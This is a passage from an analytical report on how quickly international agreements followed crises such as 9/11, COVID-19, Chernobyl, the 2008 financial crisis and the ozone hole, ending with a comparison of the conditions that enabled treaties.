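On 6 October the G7 finance ministers welcomed the FATF's decision to hold an extraordinary meeting in Washington on 29 and 30 October. *Treasury's O'Neill Urges Global Money Laundering Standards* (US State Department International Information Programs, 2001) reports that Paul O'Neill, the US treasury secretary, called at the opening session for new standards and for all countries to comply with them "swiftly". The FATF issued eight Special Recommendations on 31 October, 50 days after the attacks.

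The first told countries to ratify the 1999 convention and carry out resolution 1373. The others told them to:

- criminalise terrorist financing
- freeze and confiscate terrorist assets
- require banks to report suspicious transactions
- help other countries' investigators
- license informal money-transfer businesses
- attach the sender's name, address and account number to wire transfers
- stop terrorists from misusing charities

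The FATF could do this quickly because it already had 40 recommendations on money laundering and members who knew how to apply them. Rick McDonell, later its executive secretary, explained in a 2012 speech that this experience was relevant because criminals and people who finance terrorism generally move money by the same methods (McDonell (2012), in *Tackling terrorism financing*). A money launderer hides where money came from, while a donor to a terrorist group may hide where legally earned money is going. But a bank that records who is sending money to whom can more easily detect both.

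None of the recommendations is legally binding. The FATF gets countries to follow them partly through peer review. Officials from several member countries study another member's laws, visit the country to question regulators, police and banks, and write a report that the whole membership discusses. If a country does badly, its finance ministry has to explain the result to officials it also works with on other issues.

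Peer reviews take years to cover every member, so the FATF began with self-assessment, which was faster. Members had to assess themselves by 31 December 2001 and commit to full compliance by June 2002, according to the International Information Programs' *FATF Cracks Down on Terrorist Financing* (2001). The FATF invited all other countries to take part on the same terms. From June 2002, it would identify jurisdictions that lacked adequate measures and discuss possible counter-measures against them.

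That threat was credible because the FATF had done something similar in June 2000, when it published a list of 15 jurisdictions, including Russia, that it considered uncooperative on money laundering. When the FATF lists a country, FATF members tell their banks to take extra care with transactions there. Some foreign banks then stop doing business there, and moving money becomes slower and more expensive for companies in the listed country. In 2001 the members included the United States, Britain, Japan, Switzerland, Luxembourg, Hong Kong and Singapore, so a country that wanted to avoid them all would have had few places left to bank.

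The Council's resolution and the FATF's recommendations made up for each other's weaknesses. The resolution legally bound every state but came with no inspectors. The FATF had reviewers and a way to penalize non-compliance, though its recommendations had no legal force. Russia and mainland China were not FATF members in 2001, so the FATF could agree on technical standards without them. Both had already voted for the principle in the Council.

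### Was this legislation by fifteen states?

More than 170 UN members had no vote on Security Council resolution 1373. On 15 October, Costa Rica's representative, Bernd Niehaus, told the UN General Assembly's *25th plenary meeting* (2001) that the Council had for the first time legislated for the rest of the international community. He also criticised the Council for doing too little about Afghanistan, so Costa Rica was not simply asking it to do less.

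According to Marschik, states can normally choose whether a rule binds them, by refusing to sign a treaty or by objecting persistently while a custom forms, and they make law as legal equals. General legislation by the Council overrides both principles. Georges Abi-Saab, a legal scholar on the 2004 panel, added that the Council's actions need a basis in the Charter and are not legitimate just because the Council has taken them.

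Defenders of the resolution replied that the Charter gives the Council wide discretion to decide what threatens the peace and how to respond. The Charter's text does not limit the Council to one country or one crisis at a time. They also pointed out that the alternative was a treaty that had been open for 20 months and had almost no parties. Chesterman reports that another panellist, the lawyer Thomas Franck, called Council legislation a "tantalizing short-cut to law" and compared it with the 12 years states had spent negotiating the Convention on the Law of the Sea. Franck proposed a modest remedy, which was to require the Council to consult other states through regional groups before it adopted general rules.

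The legal reply is reasonable, but it does not answer the complaint about representation. That complaint had little effect in 2001 because almost all governments supported the resolution's aim and the resolution let them define "terrorism" themselves. Chesterman's panel report concludes that legislation by the few may be necessary, "but only with the ongoing consent of the many".

The Security Council's standing authority made it possible to bind every state in 17 days, but without a recent shock the Council used that authority much more slowly and met more resistance. In September 2003, Bush asked it to adopt a similar measure to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists. The Council had the same powers and permanent members as in 2001, and it now had a precedent, but there had been no new attack of the same size. Resolution 1540 took seven months, and Marschik notes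 that it provoked much more intense reactions. India, for example, told the Council that it would not accept obligations from treaties it had not signed.

### Most states reported, but few reports were checked

Reports to the Counter-Terrorism Committee were due in late December 2001. By January 2002 the committee had received 117, according to UN News' *UN Counter-Terrorism Committee making ‘excellent progress,’ Chair reports* (2002). Its chairman, the British ambassador Jeremy Greenstock, told the UN Security Council that after six months it had received 143 reports and replied to 62 states.

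By October 2002, a year after the committee's first meeting, 174 of the UN's 191 member states had reported. By April 2003, only São Tomé and Príncipe, Swaziland and Vanuatu had not. Even Iraq and North Korea sent reports, which Rosand attributes to a wish to appear compliant.

This response was remarkable for a UN reporting duty, but the reports showed only what governments said they had done, and the committee could not verify most of it. According to the Washington Institute's *UNSC 1373 and War Against Terror*, Greenstock called it a "monitoring and analytical committee" with no role in law enforcement. Unlike the committee that oversaw the sanctions on the Taliban, it had no explicit authority to report violations to the Council. Its outside experts worked on contracts of three months to a year. Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, warned that the reports had stretched the staff who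 processed them almost to breaking point.

At the UN Security Council's *4618th meeting* (2002), Greenstock said the committee expected no state to claim full implementation and would not declare any state "fully compliant". He said the committee was not a tribunal and that the resolution would make a difference only if governments carried it out willingly.

The reports reflected real legal change. Greenstock said that in almost every case parliaments had begun to consider or adopt new laws. The number of states that had ratified all 12 instruments against terrorism rose from two before the attacks to 24 by October 2002. But some parliaments may have only begun to consider new laws, and a law against terrorist financing has little effect if nobody supervises the banks. Terrorists could also adapt. At the same series of meetings, the delegate from Burkina Faso cited a Swiss prosecutor's statement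 that al-Qaeda had converted most of its resources into gold and diamonds.

Rosand reports that in April 2003, 18 months after the Council adopted the rules, the committee began to discuss whether it needed a way to find out what states were actually doing, beyond reading what they had written.

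## Why was pandemic cooperation fast in some respects and slow in others?

The UN Security Council adopted its first resolution on the COVID-19 pandemic 153 days after WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020. The United States and China spent much of that time arguing over whether the text could mention WHO. The resolution demanded a pause in armed conflicts but contained no rules about the disease itself. After the September 11 attacks, the Council had adopted binding rules within 17 days.

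Other parts of the response moved at very different speeds, depending largely on how many governments had to agree and what they would have to give up.

| Strand | First result | Time from WHO's declaration | Who had to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific sharing | Publication of the virus's genome, 11 January 2020 | 19 days before | One research team and a colleague abroad |
| Border closures | US entry ban, 31 January 2020 | 1 day | Each government on its own |
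| Funding and purchasing | Launch of the ACT-Accelerator, 24 April 2020 | 85 days | Willing governments, agencies and foundations |
| Changes to existing law | Adoption of the amended International Health Regulations, 1 June 2024 | 4 years 4 months | WHO's members, each with a right to opt out |
| New treaty | Adoption of the Pandemic Agreement, 20 May 2025 | 5 years 3 months | WHO's members, each of which must still ratify |

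### The genome took days

WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan, China, on 31 December 2019. Eleven days later Edward Holmes, a virologist in Sydney, posted the genome of the new coronavirus on an open website on behalf of a team in Shanghai led by Zhang Yongzhen. By 13 January the American company Moderna and US government researchers had used the published sequence to settle the design of a vaccine.

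This cooperation was between scientists, and the Chinese government slowed it down. Several Chinese laboratories had the sequence earlier, but on 3 January health officials had told them not to publish without permission. The authorities closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification" the day after the genome appeared. Publication was fast because one team could publish alone on an existing website.

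A country can suffer badly for sharing such information. In November 2021 South African scientists reported the Omicron variant, and within two days Britain and the United States had announced restrictions on travellers from southern Africa. The hardest question in the later treaty negotiations was what a country should get in return for raising the alarm.

### Governments closed borders without consulting each other

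When WHO declared the emergency, it advised against restrictions on travel and trade. The next day the United States announced a ban on most foreign nationals who had recently been in China, and many other governments followed with their own. On 11 March President Trump announced a ban on travellers from 26 European countries, and EU leaders complained that the United States had not consulted them. EU members agreed on 17 March to restrict non-essential travel from outside the bloc. By then several of them had brought back checks on their borders with one another, and Germany and France had restricted exports of masks.

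The International Health Regulations, the binding rules under which states report and respond to outbreaks, did little to prevent this. A government that goes further than WHO recommends must explain its reasons to WHO, but it faces no penalty if the reasons are poor.

Governments closed borders quickly because each could act under its own law, voters could see it acting, and much of the burden fell on foreigners. Closing borders was sometimes reasonable, as in New Zealand, which had early success in stopping transmission. But the speed of the closures is weak evidence of how quickly governments can agree on measures that burden their own countries.

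### How COVAX was meant to work

The Access to COVID-19 Tools (ACT) Accelerator was an attempt to develop tests, treatments and vaccines and share them between countries. A closing statement reprinted by MENews247 lists four organisations that ran the Accelerator's vaccine arm, COVAX: WHO; UNICEF, the UN's children's agency; Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries; and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine research.

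In early 2020 nobody knew which vaccines would work. A country that ordered only one candidate might end up with nothing, and small countries could not afford to order many. COVAX was meant to pool many countries' demand, sign contracts with several manufacturers, and share out whichever vaccines succeeded. Richer participants would pay for their own doses. Donors would pay for most of the doses for 92 lower-income countries through a fund called the Advance Market Commitment. *COVID-19 Vaccination in Developing Nations* describes COVAX as an alliance of 190 nations that expected to secure 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 and to vaccinate 20% of the population, starting with the most vulnerable.

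The Accelerator was launched much faster than it obtained money and vaccines. It began as a commitment by willing governments and organisations, and the United States took no part in the launch. COVAX then had to recruit governments and raise money from donors before it could place large orders. The first delivery under its scheme for poorer countries reached Ghana on 24 February 2021, eleven weeks after Britain gave its first vaccinations outside a trial.

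### Rich countries had already bought the early doses

Governments that did not need to wait for a common fund signed advance purchase agreements. In these agreements, a buyer commits money before regulators approve a vaccine in return for early access to doses if it works. By mid-August 2020 the United States had secured 800 million doses of at least six vaccines and Britain 340 million, according to *COVID-19 vaccine inequity in African low-income countries*. *“No Regrets” Purchasing in a pandemic* reports that some rich countries had ordered about five doses per person by that month. *More Pain, More Gain!* counts at least 45 agreements made by eight buyers, including nine each by the United States and Britain, eight by Canada and seven by the EU.

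Governments could join COVAX's vaccine pool and also buy doses for themselves, and several did both. The pool then competed with its own members for limited production. According to *Understanding the challenges to COVID-19 vaccines and treatment options*, Pfizer agreed to sell COVAX only 40 million doses and had delivered slightly more than 1 million by mid-May 2021. *Which roads lead to access?*, a study of six ways of developing the vaccines, reports that Pfizer and its partner BioNTech had committed about 67% of their doses to high-income countries, and Moderna about 80%. Novavax committed nearly half of its doses to COVAX, but its vaccine arrived late. COVAX also relied heavily on an Indian manufacturer, and India restricted exports in spring 2021 when its own cases surged.

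Shao (2024) argues in *Hoarding Vaccines or Hedging Vaccine R&D Risks?* that rich countries were not hoarding vaccines. The vaccines had a shelf life of only three to six months, so a stockpile would soon have been useless. Shao's explanation is that governments ordered too much because many candidates might have failed in trials. That motive is plausible, but orders placed as insurance still make later buyers wait longer. *“No Regrets” Purchasing in a pandemic* adds that buyers overestimated the risk of failure.

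A shared pool can insure countries against failed vaccines with fewer surplus doses than separate national purchases, which was one of the reasons for creating COVAX. But a government that relied on the pool alone would have had to trust an untested scheme and explain to voters why a neighbouring country was vaccinating first. Rich countries had also put their own populations first, on a smaller scale, in the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic, when they delayed or refused vaccine exports, according to *Relational solidarity and COVID-19*.

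By 31 January 2021, more than 90 million people worldwide had received a vaccine. In sub-Saharan Africa, which has about a billion inhabitants, reportedly only 25 people had received one outside clinical trials. *A Global Study on the Correlates of Gross Domestic Product* reports that by 25 December 2021, 57.4% of the world's population had received at least one dose, compared with 8.3% in low-income countries.

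COVAX did much better in its second year. Between January 2021 and December 2022, it delivered 1.9 billion doses to the countries supported by its donor fund, Health Policy Watch reports. By the time it closed on 31 December 2023, it had supplied nearly 2 billion doses to 146 economies. Gavi puts the vaccination rate in the 92 supported countries at 57%, compared with a global average of 67%, and estimates that COVAX helped avert more than 2.7 million deaths there. Gavi helped run COVAX, but even if the number of deaths averted was much lower, COVAX would still be one of the more useful things to come out of the crisis.

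The doses still came too late for many people. Gavi has since set aside US$500 million to buy vaccines early in the next pandemic, so it would no longer have to raise funds while richer buyers are signing contracts.

### The dispute over where the virus came from

After September 11 and the invasion of Ukraine, most governments knew within hours whom they were acting against. In 2020, by contrast, the United States and China blamed each other for the pandemic. The G7 foreign ministers failed to issue a joint statement on 25 March because the United States insisted on the term "Wuhan virus". On 14 April Trump suspended American funding for WHO, accusing it of covering up for China. The ACT-Accelerator launched ten days later without the United States, its most obvious large donor.

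Calling for an investigation into the virus's origin also risked retaliation. Australia called for an independent inquiry in April 2020, and the next month China put heavy tariffs on Australian barley. An international team did not begin work in Wuhan until January 2021. In June 2025 a WHO expert group reported that it still could not determine the origin and that China had not provided the information the group had requested.

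The dispute did the most damage in bodies that needed both American and Chinese consent, such as the Security Council. It did not stop either country from developing vaccines, and China joined COVAX in October 2020. Chatham House lists contested origins among the features that make a crisis least likely to improve governance. In this case they also weakened WHO, which had to coordinate everyone else, because it lost one side's trust whether or not it criticised China.

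### Why new law took years

In March 2021, 14 months after the emergency declaration, leaders from every region called for a treaty that would bind countries to work together on pandemics. The *IGWG 6 Statement* (2026) by the Independent Panel, a group that originally reviewed the COVID-19 response for WHO's members, quotes their slogan, "no one is safe until everyone is safe". The World Health Assembly, where WHO's members vote, started formal negotiations in December 2021. About a third of the time from the declaration to the treaty passed before negotiations began, and the public cared most during that period.

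Governments also negotiated amendments to the International Health Regulations. The Independent Panel's *It's time to deliver a PABS Annex* (2026) says that both these talks and the treaty talks continued until the last hour, and that the amendments improved the detection of threats and access to finance and medical products. The amendments also added a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". They became binding in September 2025, about four months after the Assembly adopted the treaty, because amended Regulations automatically apply to every state that does not reject them. The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025.

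#### Pathogens in exchange for vaccines

The main obstacle to the treaty is agreeing on the terms of a trade between two groups of countries. Dangerous new pathogens may appear anywhere, including in countries with no vaccine industry. Companies elsewhere need samples and genetic sequences to develop vaccines, tests and drugs. The countries that supply them want a guaranteed share of these products, because without one in 2021, many poorer countries had to wait for vaccines.

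The dispute over sharing pathogen samples and the benefits from them predates COVID-19. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to WHO because companies were using them to make vaccines that Indonesia could not afford. It took WHO's members until 2011 to agree on a framework for sharing influenza viruses and the benefits from them, and that framework does not cover other pathogens.

The Pandemic Agreement extends the idea to other pathogens through a Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS) system. In a pandemic, each participating manufacturer would aim to make 20% of its current production available to WHO, donating at least half of that and selling the rest at affordable prices. The Assembly adopted this outline in 2025 but left the working rules to the annex, which is still delaying signature.

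African governments fear that rich countries will take access to samples and data but treat sharing the benefits as optional. Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, describes their proposal for a "federated model", in which samples and data would stay under the control of the country or region that supplied them. A manufacturer that wanted access would first have to accept a data agreement with that country or region and sign a contract with WHO to share the benefits.

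Governments with large drug industries have generally preferred open access and lighter obligations because they say paperwork would slow research in an emergency and companies might not take part. Another argument for this position is that manufacturers can get the genetic sequence anyway, as they did in January 2020. Pakistan, speaking for a group of countries in the eastern Mediterranean region, replied that being able to find a sequence does not guarantee timely, lawful and traceable access to it. It also argued that countries will share faster when they know what they will get in return.

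Both arguments have some force. Strict conditions could delay the release of the next pathogen's genome by more than the Chinese government delayed the last one. But a country that expects travel bans and no vaccines has good reason not to report an outbreak. Sharing vaccines would also be politically difficult, because a rich government would have to let a fifth of its manufacturers' output leave the country just when its own voters were demanding vaccines.

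#### Sovereignty and the American withdrawal

Opponents in several countries claimed that the treaty would let WHO order lockdowns or compulsory vaccination. In May 2024 all 49 Republican senators urged President Biden to withdraw support for both the treaty and the amended Regulations. Negotiators responded by adding a clause stating that the treaty gives WHO no authority to change national laws or to impose travel bans, vaccinations or lockdowns. The clause may have helped adoption, but it also confirmed that nobody could enforce the rules in the next emergency. Slovakia still demanded a committee vote, in which 124 countries voted in favour, none voted against, and 11 abstained, including Italy, Poland and Russia.

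On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump ordered the United States to leave WHO and stop negotiating the treaty. The withdrawal took effect a year later. The US exit cannot explain most of the delay, because the talks had already missed their original deadline of May 2024. *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, quotes the health policy scholar Matthew Kavanagh, who thought an agreement among the remaining countries might be the best available outcome. The United States is home to several of the largest vaccine makers, so its absence probably makes the promised 20% harder to obtain.

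#### The annex in late 2026

Negotiators were due to present the annex to the Assembly in May 2026, but on 1 May they agreed that they needed more time (WHO, 2026). Health Policy Watch's *Member States Support Extending Talks on Pandemic Agreement Annex, Propose New ‘Method’* reports that every member state supported the extension. South Centre (2026), an organisation of developing countries, welcomed the extra year but said the talks could have ended sooner if negotiators had worked from developing countries' proposals.

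WHO had declared an international emergency over Ebola that same month, but even a current outbreak did not produce a deal. In September, one of the treaty's architects warned about the effect of further delay (Health Policy Watch, *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*, 2026). But *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), written for the advocacy group Third World Network, reports that some delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. Negotiators were still discussing which pathogens the PABS system should cover, and which laboratories and databases should take part.

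A ninth round ended on 13 November without agreement, although the Brazilian co-chair spoke of considerable progress on both access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). Further rounds will follow in January, February and March 2027. Even if negotiators meet their new deadline in May, governments will start signing the treaty more than seven years after the emergency declaration.

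### SARS and Ebola

WHO had a mandate, experts and nearly 200 members throughout this period. Earlier outbreaks also show that having an institution does not guarantee a fast response, and that WHO sometimes acted faster when its legal powers were weaker.

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), caused by a related coronavirus, appeared in southern China in November 2002. China did not report the outbreak to WHO until February 2003, and the Regulations then in force, which covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, did not require it to. WHO issued a global alert on 12 March and soon advised travellers to avoid affected places, though it had no explicit power to do so. A network of laboratories it organised identified the virus within about a month. By July the outbreak was over, after some 8,000 cases and 774 deaths. This was partly because people with SARS were most infectious when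 they were visibly ill, which made it much easier to isolate them in time.

The Assembly adopted new Regulations in May 2005, a little over two years after the alert. As with terrorist financing, the work had started before the shock. Governments had been discussing a revision since 1995, and SARS prompted them to finish it. The new rules covered any disease that might spread internationally and let WHO's director-general declare an emergency.

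Those powers did not produce a fast response to the Ebola epidemic that killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa. Guinea reported its outbreak in March 2014, and by June the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières said the epidemic was out of control. WHO officials worried that a declaration would anger the affected governments and hurt their economies. The director-general declared an emergency only on 8 August, after more than 900 deaths. The Security Council called the epidemic a threat to peace and security six weeks later, and the United States and Britain sent troops to help build treatment centres.

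WHO declared an emergency very quickly in 2026. On 15 May, a laboratory in the Democratic Republic of the Congo confirmed an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a species of Ebola virus, according to WHO's regional office for Africa (WHO AFRO). Two days later, WHO declared an international emergency in *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Its director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said in WHO (2026) that this was the first time a director-general had declared an emergency before convening a committee of experts. WHO also released US$3.9 million from an emergency fund it had created after the West African epidemic.

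The fast declaration did not contain the disease. The virus had circulated for some time before anyone detected it, and there was no approved vaccine or treatment. WHO told governments not to close their borders, arguing that closures push people towards unmonitored crossings. The Observer's *Ebola* (2026) reports that several governments restricted travel from Uganda anyway, and that Tedros was still urging them to stop in June. By August the outbreak was the second largest Ebola epidemic on record, according to Xinhua's *DR Congo Ebola outbreak remains global health emergency as cases surge* (2026).

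*Six Months Into Ebola Bundibugyo Outbreak, Conflict Is Biggest Obstacle To Response* (Cullinan, November 2026) describes armed conflict as one of the main barriers to containing the outbreak. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths by 17 November. Of the 720 deaths reported in the previous three weeks, 452 occurred outside treatment centres.

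## Which shocks led to agreements, and which did not?

The sanctions on Russia and the 2001 anti-terrorism resolution are well known partly because governments agreed on them so quickly. Any feature they share might be just as common in slow responses, so finding out what made them fast requires comparing them with cases that had other outcomes. The Chernobyl accident, the 2008 financial crisis and the discovery of the ozone hole each led to a new treaty or international institution. The accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima and the WannaCry attack led to no new treaty.

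### Chernobyl led to two treaties in five months

On 26 April 1986, operators at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine lost control of a reactor during a test. They had withdrawn most of the control rods and switched off some important safety systems. Explosions destroyed the reactor and spread radioactive dust over much of Europe. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), to which both superpowers belonged, received official word only two days later, according to *Nuclear Power Safety*, a review by the US Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO). By then, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout.

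After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, the G7 leaders called on 5 May for a treaty on reporting nuclear accidents, and on 14 May the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, used a televised address to propose an early warning system. A week later the IAEA's Board of Governors decided to have two treaties drafted. The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) records that experts from 62 states met from 21 July to 15 August and approved both drafts by consensus. The IAEA's members adopted them on 26 September, exactly five months after the accident.

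The Convention on Early Notification requires a country where an accident happens to tell the IAEA, and any state that may be physically affected, what happened and where. The Convention on Assistance sets the terms on which one country can send experts and equipment to another, including who is in charge, who pays and who is liable if the help goes wrong.

Governments had discussed emergency assistance for years before the Chernobyl accident. In 1981 the United States began seeking a treaty on it, partly because a country that advised the operators of a damaged foreign reactor might be sued over the advice. When the IAEA asked its members in 1982, 44 of the 56 countries that answered thought they might need outside help in a major accident, but most still did not want a treaty. Experts from 31 countries accepted the substance of the American terms but recommended publishing them as guidelines,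 because a treaty could take a long time. Many governments also saw a treaty as an intrusion into their own regulation of nuclear safety. GAO's *International Response To Nuclear Power Reactor Safety Concerns* (1985), published seven months before the accident, includes the US State Department's view that there was "no prospect of an imminent change".

The accident led states to turn those guidelines into law. The IAEA's *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements in Connection with a Nuclear Accident* (1984) recommended that overall control "should rest with the requesting State". The Assistance Convention keeps this arrangement but replaces "should" with "shall". The IAEA published a second set of guidelines, on reporting accidents, in 1985. GAO notes that the Soviet Union's failure to follow them strengthened the case for a binding rule.

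The IAEA was also useful because people from both blocs already worked together there. About four days after the accident, Soviet employees privately asked American colleagues where to buy a plastic film that would hold radioactive dust on the ground. The Americans named a US company.

The drafters made the treaties easy to bring into force. The notification treaty needed the consent of only three states, followed by a 30-day wait, and a government could consent just by signing. It took effect on 27 October 1986, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, and now has 136 parties. The Pandemic Agreement needs 60 ratifications. A treaty with a low threshold binds few countries at first, but willing countries can start without waiting for the rest.

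Both conventions deal only with what happens after an accident. Austria, Finland and West Germany also wanted mandatory safety standards, verified by inspections. The United States and many other members objected that this would infringe national sovereignty and cost too much. A treaty on the safety of power reactors followed only in 1994, and it relies on peer review. The notification convention does not require countries to report accidents with nuclear weapons, because the nuclear powers did not want to reveal military information. France and Italy complained that a country could decide for itself whether a release was significant enough to report. The State Department replied that a numerical threshold would require almost instant calculations from poor data.

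### Three Mile Island and Fukushima led to no new treaty

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Very little radioactivity escaped and nobody died at the time, but about 140,000 people left the area. The United States reformed its nuclear regulator, and its power companies set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. Other governments mostly drew lessons for their own reactors, since the accident had not harmed them. According to the Canadian government's page *Three Mile Island*, the accident and the crash of the satellite Cosmos 954 in northern Canada prompted a national nuclear emergency plan in 1984. Canada and the United States also agreed on a joint response plan.

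The Three Mile Island accident nevertheless helped prepare the response to Chernobyl. Technical staff at Three Mile Island grew from 10 to almost 2,000 within two weeks, which GAO cites to show how much help a serious accident might require. In the following years, the IAEA worked on the assistance guidelines and carried out its first voluntary reviews of power plants. It is therefore misleading to count the first accident as a failure and the second as a separate success.

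It is harder to explain why Fukushima did not lead to a binding global agreement. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off cooling at the Japanese plant, and three reactors melted down. Experts rated the accident at level 7, the top of the international scale, as they had Chernobyl. Within two weeks EU leaders asked for safety tests on all EU reactors, and within four months Germany decided to close its nuclear plants by 2022. But in September the IAEA's members agreed only on a non-binding action plan. Switzerland later proposed amending the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety so that its design standards would also apply to existing plants. In February 2015 the convention's members instead adopted a declaration without legal force.

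When the Fukushima accident happened in 2011, the IAEA already existed and the source of the radioactivity was known, as had been the case after Chernobyl in 1986. But the harm fell overwhelmingly on Japan, and governments had already agreed on the easier questions, notification and assistance, in treaties after Chernobyl. The main remaining proposal was for binding safety standards, which were harder to agree on and which the United States and others had opposed since 1986.

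### The 2008 financial crisis and WannaCry

The American investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008, and banks around the world became afraid to lend to one another. Many banks outside the United States had borrowed in dollars and could no longer renew their loans. Three days later the US Federal Reserve and five other central banks expanded their swap lines. Through these lines, the Federal Reserve gives dollars to a foreign central bank in exchange for its currency, and the foreign central bank lends the dollars to its own banks. The Federal Reserve had opened the first such lines in December 2007, so the central banks could build on an existing arrangement.

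On 8 October, 23 days after Lehman failed, six central banks cut interest rates together. Each already had the power to do so and wanted lower rates at home. Governments were slower to coordinate their bank rescues. Ireland guaranteed its banks' debts on 30 September without consulting its neighbours, which gave savers a reason to move money there from British banks. Euro-area leaders did not agree on a common approach until 12 October.

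The G20's leaders held their first summit in Washington on 14 and 15 November 2008, two months after Lehman Brothers failed. Their finance ministers had been meeting as the G20 since 1999. In April 2009 the leaders turned the Financial Stability Forum, also created in 1999, into the Financial Stability Board, with more members and a broader mandate. Chatham House stresses that the crisis mostly gave new roles to institutions that already existed. One of the later reforms was a scoring system for large international banks. Banks that score above a threshold automatically face closer supervision and higher capital requirements. None of this was done by treaty. Developing countries had little say in the rules, although the crisis had hurt many of them.

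Chatham House also attributes the success to equal harm, but it overstates the case when it says that all major economies faced bank failures and frozen credit. China's large banks did not fail, although its exports fell sharply. The G20 countries did share a recession, and most of them wanted the same remedies, such as lower interest rates and more public spending, for domestic reasons.

WannaCry also spread quickly through an international network, but cyber security had no counterpart to the central banks. Governments needed one another's help less, because organisations could protect themselves by installing a fix that Microsoft had released in March 2017, two months before the attack. WannaCry disrupted more than a third of England's health service trusts, many of which had not updated their systems. The attackers used a hacking tool stolen from the US National Security Agency, and governments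 that rely on such tools had little interest in a strict treaty.

A UN group of government experts had agreed in 2015 on voluntary norms against attacking critical infrastructure in peacetime, which gave governments something to build on. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had called for a "Digital Geneva Convention" in February 2017, but governments had no draft treaty. In June, a month after the WannaCry attack, the next UN group ended without agreeing on a report. Chatham House credits WannaCry with making it clearer that hospitals are off limits, but this is a modest result given that the attack cost billions of dollars.

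### Governments signed the ozone treaty before the cause was proved

The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet radiation that can cause cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. In May 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica in early spring was about 40% lower than in the 1960s. US and Japanese satellites had not revealed the loss because their computers rejected such low readings as errors.

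Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987 (Earth Magazine, *Benchmarks*). It entered into force in January 1989 and limited the production and use of eight chemicals.

*The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (Benedick, 2005) shows that governments signed the treaty without clear proof of danger, though people often describe it as a response to such proof. Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, recalls that most scientists considered the ozone hole an anomaly during the talks, because it did not fit their models and might have had natural causes. Thirty years of measurements had shown no significant loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, where most people live. Strong evidence against CFCs came in March 1988, six months after the signing. Governments then tightened the treaty and eventually extended it to more than 90 chemicals.

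Benedick calls the treaty preventive action and denies that it was a response to any harmful event. He probably understates the effect of the ozone hole, and he had reason to present the treaty as a triumph of foresight. According to the International Institute for Sustainable Development's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, news of the hole became a worldwide sensation and the public feared skin cancer. Voters could worry about the hole while scientists still disagreed about its cause.

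Preparation helped here too. Governments had adopted a framework treaty in Vienna in March 1985, two months before the discovery became public. The treaty didn't limit CFCs, but it gave governments a forum for negotiating limits. About 150 scientists from several countries had been working on a joint assessment since 1984, so the negotiators had a common set of data.

The technical solutions were less ready. European governments, Japan and the Soviet Union said that substitutes for CFCs did not exist or cost too much. Benedick's team came across official European Community instructions drafted on a French chemical company's letterhead. But DuPont, the largest American producer, had endorsed international limits in 1986. Private research later produced many of the substitutes, as Benedick acknowledged in 2001. The treaty allowed for the uncertainty about substitutes by setting up expert panels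 to review the evidence regularly, so governments could begin with modest limits and revise them.

### Which conditions matter?

A common explanation of such cases is that a shock leads to an international agreement when five conditions are already in place:

- an existing institution with the expertise and standing to bring governments together
- clear attribution of the harm to a cause
- harm that crosses borders
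- political interests that favour cooperation
- solutions that governments can adopt quickly

Chatham House uses four factors: the framing of the incident as a shared crisis, legitimate authority, existing channels for joint decisions, and aligned incentives.

The five conditions and the four factors both include institutions and political incentives, which the cases support best. Attribution and cross-border harm, from the five conditions, roughly correspond to framing in the four factors, because they affect whether people see a crisis as shared. The five conditions leave out legitimate authority, and the four factors leave out ready solutions, although Chatham House recommends preparing treaty texts in advance.

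Governments do not need proof of the cause to sign a treaty, and they signed the Montreal Protocol before they had it. Even after Chernobyl, where the source was obvious, experts finished drafting the treaties on 15 August, ten days before the review of the accident recorded in the IAEA's *Post-Accident Review Meeting* (1986). Clear attribution is not sufficient for a treaty either, since none followed Three Mile Island or Fukushima.

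The evidence is also mixed on whether a crisis is more likely to lead to lasting governance if it hurts all the major powers equally, as Chatham House thinks. The September 11 attacks took place in one country, yet the Security Council imposed binding obligations on every state within 17 days. COVID-19 hurt all the major powers, but they still quarrelled. Equal harm may matter more when the powers have to restrict themselves than when they are acting against a common enemy.

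An institution can have legitimate authority without the power to compel states. The IAEA could not order any state to sign the Chernobyl treaties, but it could bring experts together and supply drafts, which was enough for a narrow agreement that the Soviet Union also wanted. The Security Council needed far stronger powers in 2001 because it was imposing duties on states that had not negotiated them.

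Political alignment is the hardest condition to test, because once governments have signed a treaty, their interests look aligned in hindsight. Alignment explains little unless someone could have seen it beforehand. In May 1985 the State Department knew most governments' positions on a nuclear assistance treaty and expected no change. That forecast proved wrong within about a year and a half. A similar assessment before an AI incident could be just as wrong, whether it predicted agreement or not.

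### How long each response took

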